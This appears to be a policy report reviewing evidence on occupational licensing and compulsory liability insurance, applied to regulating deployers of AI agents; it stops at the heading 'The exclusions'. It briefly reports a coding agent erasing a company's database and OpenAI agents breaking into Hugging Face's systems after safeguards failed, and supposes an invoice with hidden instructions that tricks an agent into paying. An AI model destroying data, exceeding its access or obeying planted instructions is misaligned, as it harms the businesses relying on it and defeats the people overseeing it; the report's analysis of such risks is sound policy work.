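In a licensed trade, a government board decides who may work, whereas in Texas, surety companies had a large say in which oil producers stayed in business. Applicants for a license usually have to prove skill rather than wealth. About one in five employed Americans aged 16 to 64 holds such a license, according to Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022). States often license different jobs, so economists can compare similar workers under different rules. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not.

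### How a license is supposed to work

An applicant first has to meet entry requirements. A truck driver takes a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician may spend years in classes and an apprenticeship. License holders then have continuing duties, such as following a safety code or taking refresher courses. If they neglect these duties, the licensing board can fine them or take the license away.

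The threat of losing a license can influence people who have little to fear from a lawsuit. A judgment-proof contractor cannot pay damages but still has future earnings to lose, and the licensing board can act even if no victim sues. But the threat works only to the extent that the board can detect bad work and is willing to punish it.

The economist Hayne Leland made a well-known case for licensing in 1979, based on buyers' inability to judge quality. Suppose half of a town's electricians are well trained and homeowners cannot tell which half. Rewiring a room is worth $500 to a homeowner if a trained electrician does it and $300 otherwise, so homeowners will pay at most $400, the average. If trained electricians need at least $420 a job to make a living, they leave the trade, and the price falls to $300 because only untrained electricians remain. If the state requires training, homeowners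 will pay up to $500 and trained electricians can stay in the trade.

In Carl Shapiro's 1986 model, licensing affects the decision to train. An electrician has little reason to spend a year on training that customers cannot see and will not pay extra for, unless a license requires it. Shapiro also showed that licensing helps customers who value quality most at the expense of those who would rather save money. For example, a homeowner who would have been happy with a $300 job now has to pay at least $420 or do without.

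The case against licensing is partly that people already in the trade often help set the test, and they gain from making it hard for others to join. Dentists on North Carolina's licensing board tried to stop other businesses from whitening teeth, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. A new license requirement also often exempts existing workers, so only newcomers have to meet it. With fewer suppliers, prices rise, and some customers do the work themselves or put it off. License holders who face less competition may also work less carefully.

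### Whether homeowners look for a license

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website for home improvement jobs. A homeowner posts a job, and professionals reply with a price. The homeowner can see each professional's star rating and number of reviews, and sometimes a badge confirming that the professional is licensed.

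The delay in showing the badge creates a natural experiment. Professionals upload proof of their license, and the website typically takes six days to check it before showing the badge, so the same plumber can bid for jobs shortly before and after the badge appears. The website's staff said that the length of the delay had nothing to do with the professional, so a jump in hiring when the badge appears would show how much customers value it.

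Farronato and colleagues found no such jump. They studied about 1.9 million bids from 2015, 7 percent of which led to a recorded hire, and their margin of error allows for a change of about one percentage point. By contrast, a professional's first review raised the chance of being hired by 2.8 percentage points. By their most favorable estimate, the badge was worth about as much as cutting a $200 price to $197.

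Homeowners may ignore the badge because they assume everyone on the website is licensed. In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for their home, half listed price among their three main reasons for choosing that person, and fewer than 1 percent listed a license. Only 61 percent knew the person was licensed, and about half of those found out when they signed the contract. More than a third did not know whether the law required a license for the job. Yet 53 percent supported licensing rules and 16 percent opposed them. Many people seem to rely on the state to keep bad workers out, like the Washington homeowners who took registration as proof of competence.

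In the published version of the study, Farronato and colleagues (2024) add some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes. If so, a license would help newcomers most, because they have no reviews yet, but the 2020 version contains only weak evidence of this.

### What stricter rules did to prices and ratings

Licensing could improve the work even if nobody looks for the badge. To test this, Farronato and colleagues scored how strict the licensing rules were for 18 occupations in 44 states, using fees, exams, minimum ages, and required education and experience. The table gives examples of weak, average and strict rules, spaced one standard deviation apart.

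| Strictness | Example | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Painting contractors in Massachusetts | A $250 fee |
| Average | Pest control workers in Oregon | Age 18, $206 in fees, two exams |
| Strict | Plumbers in Rhode Island | Age 22, $737 in fees, two exams, five hours of class, five years of experience |

Each step up in licensing strictness reduced the number of bids on a job by about 2 percent and raised the price customers paid by 3.2 percent. Most of the price increase fell on expensive jobs. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, the estimated increase is 21 percent, with a wide margin of error.

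Customers in states with stricter rules were about as likely as those elsewhere to leave a five-star review or use the website again. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a rise of more than about one percentage point in five-star reviews. Because states with strict rules might attract different kinds of jobs, Farronato and colleagues also accounted for details customers gave about each job, such as the size of the house, and the results hardly changed.

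The comparison leaves out every occupation that a state did not regulate at all, so it shows what happens when a state makes a license harder to get but offers little evidence on the effect of requiring one for the first time.

### Whether a customer finds anyone at all

Blair and Fisher (2022) compared licensed and unlicensed work in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, using 21.5 million requests made in 2019 on HomeAdvisor, a website that sells customers' requests to professionals as leads. A request counts as accepted if at least one professional buys it, and 58 percent of requests were accepted. Blair and Fisher based their main estimates on a random tenth of the requests to save computing time.

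The study compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. For instance, remodeling a bathroom requires a license in Essex County, Massachusetts, but not in Rockingham County, New Hampshire. Across these borders, a license requirement reduced the share of requests that were accepted by 13.9 percentage points, or about a quarter.

A New Jersey law had a similar effect. After the state began licensing swimming pool contractors in July 2019, the share of pool requests that anyone accepted fell about 11 percentage points from a base of 67 percent, and it was still well below its earlier level two years later. Requests for pool cleaning, which the law exempted, showed no clear change, so it is unlikely that something else in New Jersey caused the drop.

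The number of requests did not rise when a job required a license, so the acceptance rate must have fallen because fewer professionals were available. Blair and Fisher estimate that licensing a job reduced professionals' gains from using the website by 37 percent and the website's gains by 28 percent, while customers did not measurably gain.

The result for customers is the weakest of these. Blair and Fisher infer customers' gains from how often they searched, assuming that people search more for a service when they value it more. But customers who cannot tell safe wiring from unsafe wiring would not search more even if licensing prevented fires. HomeAdvisor also admits only licensed professionals to jobs that need a license, so unlicensed workers who leave the website may still find work elsewhere, and the shortage in the whole market was probably smaller than the one online. Fisher worked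 for Angi, HomeAdvisor's owner, which earns money when professionals accept requests.

### Gains and losses across the country

Kleiner and Soltas estimated the effects of licensing on workers and customers across all the occupations that some states license and others do not. Using a national survey of workers, they compared states where a large share of an occupation's workers held a license with states where few did. Licensing all workers in an occupation rather than none raised wages by 15 percent and reduced employment in the occupation by 29 percent. It also added about 0.4 years of schooling and delayed young people's entry into the occupation by much longer than that.

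Kleiner and Soltas conclude that licensing reduced the combined value of the licensed occupations to workers and customers by about 12 percent. Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss, because higher wages made up for only 60 percent of the cost of the required training. For every $10 that licensing added to the price of a service, customers valued the service about $8 more. This suggests that licensing improved the work, or at least customers' opinion of it, but not by enough to justify the price increase.

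The calculation assumes that customers can judge what they are buying and that nobody else gets hurt. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge this, giving the example of passersby at a building site, whose safety isn't reflected in the price the customer pays. Licensing electricians or builders could therefore be worth more than Kleiner and Soltas estimate.

Their average also combines very different effects across occupations. Licensing raised customers' valuation more in occupations that more states already licensed. If that pattern continues beyond the data, licensing would raise valuation by 50 percent in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, which is enough to make the license worthwhile. It would add nothing in occupations that no state licenses, such as waiting tables. States may have mostly chosen the right occupations at these two extremes and made more mistakes in between,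 but this extrapolation is weak evidence.

### Licensed and unlicensed Uber drivers

Uber's app records how hard drivers brake and accelerate, which provides a measure of safety that does not depend on customers' opinions. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers in two places.

To get a license in New York City, Uber drivers must take a defensive driving course and a 24-hour class, pass a fingerprint check, and spend at least $2,000. New Jersey has no such license. Drivers from both places can pick up passengers in New Jersey, and Uber mostly sends whoever is closest, so passengers there get a licensed or unlicensed driver largely by chance. Houston also required a license until a state law abolished the requirement in May 2017.

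Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved drivers' ratings or driving. In Houston, drivers who joined after the licensing change did as well on both measures as those who had held a license, although the two groups differed greatly in age and experience.

Ratings and hard braking give conflicting results on the quality of licensed drivers. In an early draft, Hall and colleagues reported that licensed drivers in New Jersey got ratings about 0.05 stars lower than unlicensed ones but braked hard slightly less often. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, covers a related analysis from Hicks's doctoral dissertation in its May 2026 review, *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*. According to the review, the dissertation found the same pattern in New Jersey and the reverse in Houston, where previously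 licensed drivers had better ratings but braked hard more often.

CLEAR rated the causal evidence as low in both places. Uber's way of assigning rides makes the passengers comparable but not the drivers, and a New York driver may differ from a New Jersey driver in many ways besides the license. Uber also already collects ratings from every passenger, so a license may add little. A co-author of the early draft worked for Uber, which had a financial interest in lighter rules.

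### What customers cannot rate

Customers usually review a job soon after it ends, and they can only review what they have noticed by then. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the homeowner may discover long after the time for leaving a review has passed. People who weren't customers can't leave a review at all, even if they are harmed, such as a neighbor whose apartment burns because of bad wiring next door.

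Rare disasters hardly affect average ratings, however costly they are. Suppose that one wiring job in 10,000 starts a fire that does $300,000 of damage, and that strict licensing halves the number of fires. That would save $15 per job, about twice the $8 that one step up in strictness added to the average price on the website. But even if all 122,530 hires in the satisfaction data had been wiring jobs, strict licensing would have prevented only about six fires, too few to change the average rating visibly. The fire figures are invented, but they show that licensing could save more than it adds to prices while ratings stay flat.

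Neither of the home-services studies counted fires, electric shocks or collapsed decks. Farronato and colleagues do cite a 1981 study of electricians and a 1980 study of California contractors among those that found stricter rules didn't improve quality, or even lowered it. Both predate online reviews by decades, and modern injury records would be a much better test.

Two studies in health care, where doctors and dentists can measure the results, also found no improvement in health from stricter rules. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of Air Force recruits, which found that those who grew up in states with the strictest requirements for dentists did not have better teeth, although there was evidence that dental work cost more there. Another study found no improvement in birth weight or birth injuries when states made nurse-midwives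 work under a doctor's supervision. Both studies, like the one on home improvement, tested additional restrictions on people who already needed a license.

### Early midwives and maternal deaths

The clearest benefit comes from the first licensing of midwives. In the early twentieth century, about 650 American women died for every 100,000 live births. Most women gave birth at home with either a doctor or a midwife, and most states let anyone work as a midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require a license. Anderson and colleagues compared the change in deaths after these laws with the change in states that kept their existing rules.

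Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or close to 50 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If the whole improvement came from those births, their patients' risk of dying fell by about 18 percent.

Better hygiene or medicine might have arrived at the same time as the laws, so Anderson and colleagues checked whether deaths from other causes also fell. Deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when a state began to license midwives. Maternal deaths had not started to fall faster in the years before the laws. Anderson and colleagues found a similar result in the mortality records of more than 500 towns and cities, some of which had passed their own rules.

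Doctors, who competed with midwives, campaigned for the midwife licensing laws and blamed midwives for the infections that caused about half of maternal deaths. Studies at the time found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. The laws still saved lives, so licensing can do some good even when competitors ask for it.

Licensing has also helped in child care, a modern service whose quality parents find hard to judge. A study cited by Anderson and colleagues found that state rules reduced the number of child care centers but raised the quality of those that remained.

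### When licensing raised quality

Instruction and exams for midwifery licenses addressed what was killing patients by covering how to keep hands and equipment clean, recognize a dangerous labor, and call a doctor in time. Many states also prohibited midwives from using forceps or drugs. Deaths from infection and from other complications both fell. Deaths fell by about 5 percent even in states that required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school may have done better, but the difference could be due to chance.

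The number of requirements in a license is a poor measure of its quality. A minimum age or a high fee makes a trade harder to enter without checking for anything that hurts customers. New York's license for Uber drivers requires a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which may well help passengers in wheelchairs but has no obvious connection to how smoothly a driver brakes. A licensing authority also has to know what causes harm before it can write a test for it, which would be difficult when licensing the use of AI agents.

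Families in 1910 could not check for themselves whether a midwife was safe, because nobody could see bacteria on her hands, and they increasingly chose doctors because they believed doctors were safer. A homeowner can see whether a wall is badly painted, and a passenger can feel whether a driver is reckless, so in those trades reviews already do much of what a license is supposed to do. Electrical work is harder to classify, because the customer can see that the light goes on but not whether the wire behind the wall will overheat.

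The evidence on discipline is thinner. Midwifery laws reduced deaths by about 9 percent in towns and cities and by less than 4 percent in the countryside. By many accounts, officials enforced the laws more strictly in towns and cities, so the gap is consistent with enforcement having an effect. But it could also be due to chance, or to the many other differences between town and country.

Punishing people who work without a license is also different from disciplining those who have one. Kleiner, who worked on both the Uber study and the national one, describes a Florida police operation in which deputies posed as homeowners and arrested 118 people for unlicensed work such as painting and installing recessed lights. He doubts that this was a good use of public money. Such arrests protect license holders from competition, but they don't stop a licensed electrician from doing unsafe wiring.

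## Whether compulsory liability insurance reduces harm

A liability insurer pays for the harm its customers cause, so it has a financial reason to make them careful, whereas a licensing board has to look for bad work and loses no money if it misses some. But insurance also creates moral hazard, so requiring it makes firms more careful only if the insurer's influence outweighs this effect. Economists have studied this for fuel tanks and for cars, with opposite results.

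### How an insurer can change conduct

Insurers have five main ways to influence a customer, and each has its own requirements.

| Tool | How it encourages care | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing by risk | Careful customers pay less | Visible features that predict harm |
| Deductible | The customer pays the first part of each loss | A customer that still has money when the claim arrives |
| Inspection or monitoring | The insurer finds faults before they do harm | Experts or good data, and a premium large enough to pay for them |
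| Condition of cover | The customer must take certain precautions | Knowledge of which precautions work |
| Refusal | The customer must improve or close | A law that makes cover compulsory, and officials who enforce it |

Deductibles may do little unless they are large. In the earlier example, a deployer spends on care only when it has more than $200,000 at stake, so a $10,000 deductible would change nothing. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers make good regulators, describe a deductible as just the uninsured part of a loss. Trout, who reports their argument, replies that even small deductibles can have a large effect on behavior.

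Inspecting a small firm is expensive relative to its premium. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Software monitoring costs less. Trout cites a study of American drivers in which the safer ones tended to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer. An AI agent's purchases and commands usually leave electronic records, so an insurer could monitor a deployer similarly if the deployer shared those records.

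Insurers can enforce a policy condition most strongly when they can refuse to pay for a customer who broke it. But the victim may then get nothing, which defeats one purpose of compulsory insurance. Faure and Li explain that European car insurers therefore cannot use a breach of the policy as a defense against the victim. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the insurer would have to pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from the deployer. The risk of having to repay the insurer would give a deployer with few assets little reason to follow the policy's conditions.

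### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that compulsory insurance reduces harm comes from gas stations. Underground fuel tanks rust and leak, and the fuel can contaminate drinking water. Cleaning up a large leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. Federal rules issued in 1988 therefore required tank owners to carry at least $1 million of coverage for each leak, either from an insurer or through a state fund.

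*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana. All three states began with funds that charged tank owners a small flat fee, typically $100 a year per tank, and raised the rest from a gasoline tax. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

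Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004, one large insurer's basic price was $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 percent. In 1997, for a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975 and no protection against rust, one insurer quoted $3,800 a year, another quoted $5,610, and a third refused to cover it.

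The table shows the average number of leaks per year for every 100 sites, including sites that had closed.

| State | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against rust. But the rate fell further in Michigan than in Illinois, by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference prevented more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

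That estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5. Measured against that figure, private insurance prevented closer to 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect. Some of these gains probably came from owners doing early what the federal deadline would soon have required, but that cannot explain all of them, since Michigan's rate stayed below Illinois's in most years through 2003.

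About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, where owners removed more of their old tanks. The other half came from stations that closed. The stations Michigan lost were more prone to leaks, although it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois. The Texas bond requirement had a similar effect on oil producers.

Private insurance also gives owners a reason to hide leaks, since reporting one can mean paying a deductible and a higher premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that this distorted the results much, because the federal penalty for concealing a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a station's soil first.

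The study shows that cover priced by risk prevented more leaks than cover at a flat fee. It does not show what a requirement achieves by itself, because all three states required cover. A flat-fee state fund for victims of AI agents would use the same pricing approach as Illinois.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work on small businesses, including many gas stations, even though they ignore safety rules and escape fines by going bankrupt. In this respect, the study is encouraging for small deployers of AI agents. Insurers could price coverage for a gas station's tank without a long inspection, because the tank's age and material predict leaks well.

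An insurer of AI agents would need similar predictors. It might ask whether an agent can spend money without approval, which systems it can reach with its access tokens, and whether it can delete the backups. PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent erased, apparently did not know how much its token allowed, so an insurer would have had to test the token rather than rely on the company's answers. No insurer yet has enough claims to know how large a discount to give for each precaution.

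### Compulsory car insurance and traffic deaths

The main evidence that compulsory cover can increase harm comes from car insurance. The number of states requiring it rose from 22 in 1975 to 45 by 1997. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) used these changes in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* to study whether insured drivers take less care. In states with traditional liability rules, the new laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent.

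Cohen and Dehejia estimate that traffic deaths rose by about 2 percent for each percentage point of drivers who became insured. They looked only at changes in insurance that resulted from compulsory insurance laws. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would be misleading, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous.

Together, these figures imply that a typical law raised deaths by almost 5 percent. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change. The main estimate was negative, the estimate for the four years around each law was positive, and neither was statistically significant. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who bought insurance became less careful, while those who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law.

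This explanation does not fully reconcile the results, because the 2 percent figure also depends on how deaths changed when the laws took effect. The data on uninsured drivers begin in 1976, six years after the rest of the data, so the two estimates may cover different years. Moral hazard among the newly insured is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Two related findings also suggest that drivers respond to what they stand to lose. *On the Road Again* found higher death rates in states that raised the minimum amount of cover between 1982 and 2006. Cohen and Dehejia found that deaths rose by about 6 percent under no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents. However, Trout cites a 2010 review by the research organization RAND that found no conclusive evidence of more accidents under such laws.

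The finding that newly insured drivers became less careful fits poorly with the theory of the judgment-proof firm. Many uninsured drivers have few assets, and the theory predicts that someone with no assets to lose would not become less careful after buying insurance. Perhaps these drivers had wages or savings that a court could reach. A deployer with moderate assets, like the $400,000 firm in the earlier example, may be in the same position.

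Drivers also risk their own lives in a crash, so they have a reason to be careful even when insured. Most deployers face no such risk, so moral hazard could be worse among them. However, insurers in the years Cohen and Dehejia studied could not monitor driving as closely as software now allows. Compulsory insurance also has benefits that a count of deaths leaves out, chiefly compensation for victims whom the driver could not have paid.

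### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the existing product closest to insurance for AI agents. Companies generally choose whether to buy it, so its history is better evidence of how well insurers' tools work than of the effect of a legal requirement. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers did little to make their customers more secure.

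One reason was that companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so insurers could not tell how common those attacks were or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

Insurers also had trouble judging individual customers. They relied on long questionnaires, which might cover whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but often missed how it had set this up. Stricter checks could drive customers to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and better security often did not lower them.

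Insurers did not always learn which precautions worked, even after a successful attack. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want the findings recorded or shared, because a plaintiff might use them in court. This protected the attacked customer from liability but left others just as exposed to similar attacks.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the big cloud providers, and agree on requiring precautions such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

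Trout adds that even a crude premium has some value, because a company that pays more as it grows has to take account of the extra risk before expanding. Such a premium still does not reward care. Trout also notes that insurers have kept cyber claims well below premiums, but that only shows that they charge enough, since an insurer can profit from careless customers by charging high premiums.

Neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff compare the number of breaches at insured companies with the number at similar uninsured ones, so the improvements Trout describes are encouraging but don't yet show that insurance reduces harm. They do suggest that insurers of AI agents should use automatic checks from the start instead of questionnaires.

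### Insurers or paid certifiers

Several American proposals would have AI developers hire government-licensed private organizations to certify their safety. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the companies whose securities they rated. He would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurers judging the risk would lose money if they got it wrong.

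Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but he thinks this still works because a faulty product usually hurts its buyer. A developer's customers have less reason to demand safety when its AI is likely to harm somebody else.

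An insurer also needs customers, though, and may underprice a risk to win them. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes do this deliberately to collect data on claims. He also mentions the suspicion that underwriters sell cheap policies against slow-developing harm and leave the losses to their successors. Weil accepts that having money at stake is not enough, and would also require insurers to hold adequate capital and customers to bear part of each loss. His argument is strongest for everyday failures of AI agents, such as unauthorized purchases, because the claims arrive soon enough that an insurer that charged too little quickly loses money.

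Weil expects the government's job to be simple. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, without having to judge which AI models are safe. This seems too optimistic, because a regulator cannot tell whether an insurer has enough capital without some idea of how much claims from its AI customers might cost.

### Other objections to insuring AI

Insurers could help their customers avoid lawsuits without making anybody safer. Abraham and Schwarcz give examples from other kinds of insurance, including pointless box-checking and hiding information. Trout acknowledges this risk and proposes clearer liability and compulsory incident reporting, which would leave less to dispute in court. He points to workplace injuries in the United States, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after laws had made employers clearly liable. Machinery and working methods also changed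 in those years, so insurers may account for only part of the decline.

Schwarcz and Wolff's objection about missing data applies to AI agents too, because companies do not have to report most of the agents' failures. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and charged more because of the uncertainty. Trout adds that it is fairly cheap to test an AI system by attacking it, which nobody could do to a nuclear plant. Even without such tests, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

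These replies show that insurers can price a new risk to cover their losses. Making customers careful is harder because insurers must also tell safe customers from dangerous ones. Extra charges for uncertainty could drive out careful deployers along with careless ones, unless the careful ones can prove their safety cheaply. Weil expects such charges to encourage AI companies to be more open, but large developers can afford the necessary tests more easily than small deployers.

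AI also changes faster than most things that insurers cover. Weil responds that commercial liability policies usually last only a year, and that an insurer can reassess a developer after a major change, such as training a much larger model. But a deployer may use another company's model, and that company could update it without the deployer knowing what had changed, so the insurer would need notice from the developer as well.

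Compulsory insurance would also let insurers decide who may use AI. Faure and Li warn that they would become "de facto licensors", and that a useful technology could disappear if no insurer would cover it. Weil replies that if a company cannot afford the premium, the requirement steers it away from activities that do more harm than good. That is true only if the premium reflects the company's risk and isn't inflated because the insurer doesn't know how large that risk is.

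This objection is more serious now that insurers are seeking to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests for such exclusions, according to an April 2026 news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A state that made cover compulsory while insurers were withdrawing it could unintentionally ban many deployers.

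Weil concedes that no insurer could pay for the worst disasters AI might cause, and he would leave those losses to other measures, including government backstops. He argues that insurance would still help, because containing and monitoring AI agents prevents small accidents as well as large ones. He notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems after safeguards failed, and that preventing a catastrophe would depend on the same kinds of safeguards.

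### Large developers and small deployers

Trout thinks a narrow insurance requirement with high limits would be better than a broad one with modest limits. His preferred law would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic harm, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. He would like a single specialized insurer to provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would not let developers use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would not be independent enough to restrain its owner.

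Trout works for an AI insurer, which he says did not pay for this research. His proposal does not obviously serve his employer's interests, since a mutual insurer owned by the developers would write the largest policies.

He mainly argues that insurers work hardest to prevent harm when one claim could ruin them. Insurers with many small policies can learn from claims as they come in, but those with a few enormous policies have to study the danger in advance. He cites research suggesting that insurance sometimes increases frequent, minor pollution but reduces major accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. If AI follows the same pattern, insurance will do least to prevent the small mistakes that most deployers' agents make.

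A mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit too. A few large developers could watch one another closely, as the owners of American nuclear plants do through their mutual. This would be much harder for thousands of deployers, many of which might close or change their business within a year. Most deployers also do no research on AI models and cannot retrain an agent, though they can limit what it may buy or delete.

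Weil's point about harm to outsiders also applies less well to many deployers. An AI purchasing agent's mistakes, for example, mostly harm the deployer's own customers.

Limited assets are a stronger reason to require insurance from small deployers than from large developers. A requirement that covered only catastrophes caused by leading developers would not help the victims if a two-person company's agent deleted a database and the company could not pay for the loss.

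An insurer of small deployers would have a different problem, because many of their agents run on the same few models. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that the failure of one model could affect many applications at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year, but an insurer with 10,000 customers using the same model could face claims from many of them at once.

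This correlated risk could also make insurers more useful. Suppose a thorough test of the shared model costs $500,000. No small deployer would pay for that, but an insurer could spread the cost over its 10,000 customers at $50 each. It could then charge more to insure agents that use a dangerous model, which would put pressure on the model's developer, even one that had bought no insurance.

The insurer would have this incentive only if deployers were liable for the model's mistakes. Weil and colleagues expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability when an AI system lacks a necessary ability or pursues the wrong goal. They expect users to be liable for misusing a system or relying on it in ways they should have known were unreasonably dangerous. If courts divide liability this way, a deployer's policy will often pay nothing, however much cover the law requires.

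### Proposals for compulsory insurance in Europe

The European Parliament has called for compulsory insurance twice. In its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a scheme for robots like the one for cars, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. In a 2020 resolution, it proposed making the operators of high-risk AI systems liable even without fault and requiring them to insure that liability. Other operators would have been liable only if at fault. Parliament also opposed using public money to fill gaps in insurance in the 2020 resolution.

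Faure and Li thought that Parliament was moving too quickly. They objected that "high-risk" systems were not necessarily the ones that could bankrupt their operators, and they wanted evidence that insurers would offer enough cover before a law required it. They also criticized Parliament for accepting only insurance. International conventions on industrial accidents and nuclear power allow other kinds of financial security, and BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon spill without insurance. Ship owners cover one another through mutual associations, and Faure and Li suggested that hospitals using AI for diagnosis could do the same.

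They also wanted to require insurance from only one party, whoever controls the activity. Parliament's proposal could have required several companies to insure against the same accident. Car insurance is simpler because the victim claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from anyone else responsible, such as a software developer.

For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to insure the deployer, since it decides what the agent does and for whom. Victims would not have to work out whether the model or the deployer's instructions caused the harm. But the usual cap on damages in vendor contracts might limit what the deployer's insurer could recover from the developer. Deployers would then pay through their premiums for faults they could not fix, though they could still choose a safer model.

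The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but it left the question of whether to require insurance for a later review. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, and Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press.

The withdrawal still matters for insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably would not make AI companies bear the costs they cause without liability. They were replying to a draft report in which a California working group suggested that insurance alone could do so.

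## What insurers now cover and exclude for AI agents

A law requiring deployers to buy insurance achieves little if insurers won't sell useful policies. In late 2026, many American insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, while a few specialist insurers had begun selling cover designed for those risks.

### How one mistake falls between policies

Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of loss. General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage and a few other harms such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when poor work costs a client money. Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking and data breaches, and crime insurance mainly covers theft and fraud.

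Suppose a bookkeeping firm's AI agent uses a client's money to pay $80,000 for a canceled order, and the supplier goes bankrupt before refunding the money. General liability insurance does not apply, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The cyber insurer can object that nobody broke into the firm's systems, and the crime insurer can object that nobody stole anything. Professional liability insurance fits best, since the client can sue the firm for bad work. But if the $80,000 had been the firm's own, no client would have a reason to sue, and that policy would pay nothing.

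Coverage is less clear when fraud is involved. If the supplier had hidden instructions in an invoice to trick the agent, the cyber insurer might have to pay, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether such a trick counts as unauthorized access to a computer. A policy that defines "user" as only employees and contractors may also not cover what an agent does, according to advice to security officers that CSIS cites.

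Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to a July 2026 report described in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) produced the report with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. AIUC is a startup that certifies and insures agents, so it profits if businesses come to distrust silent cover.

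Silent cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, can still pay, so a deployer may be better off with it than with an explicit exclusion. But nobody knows whether it will pay until a claim arrives. CSIS cites an example from outside AI. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

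### The exclusions

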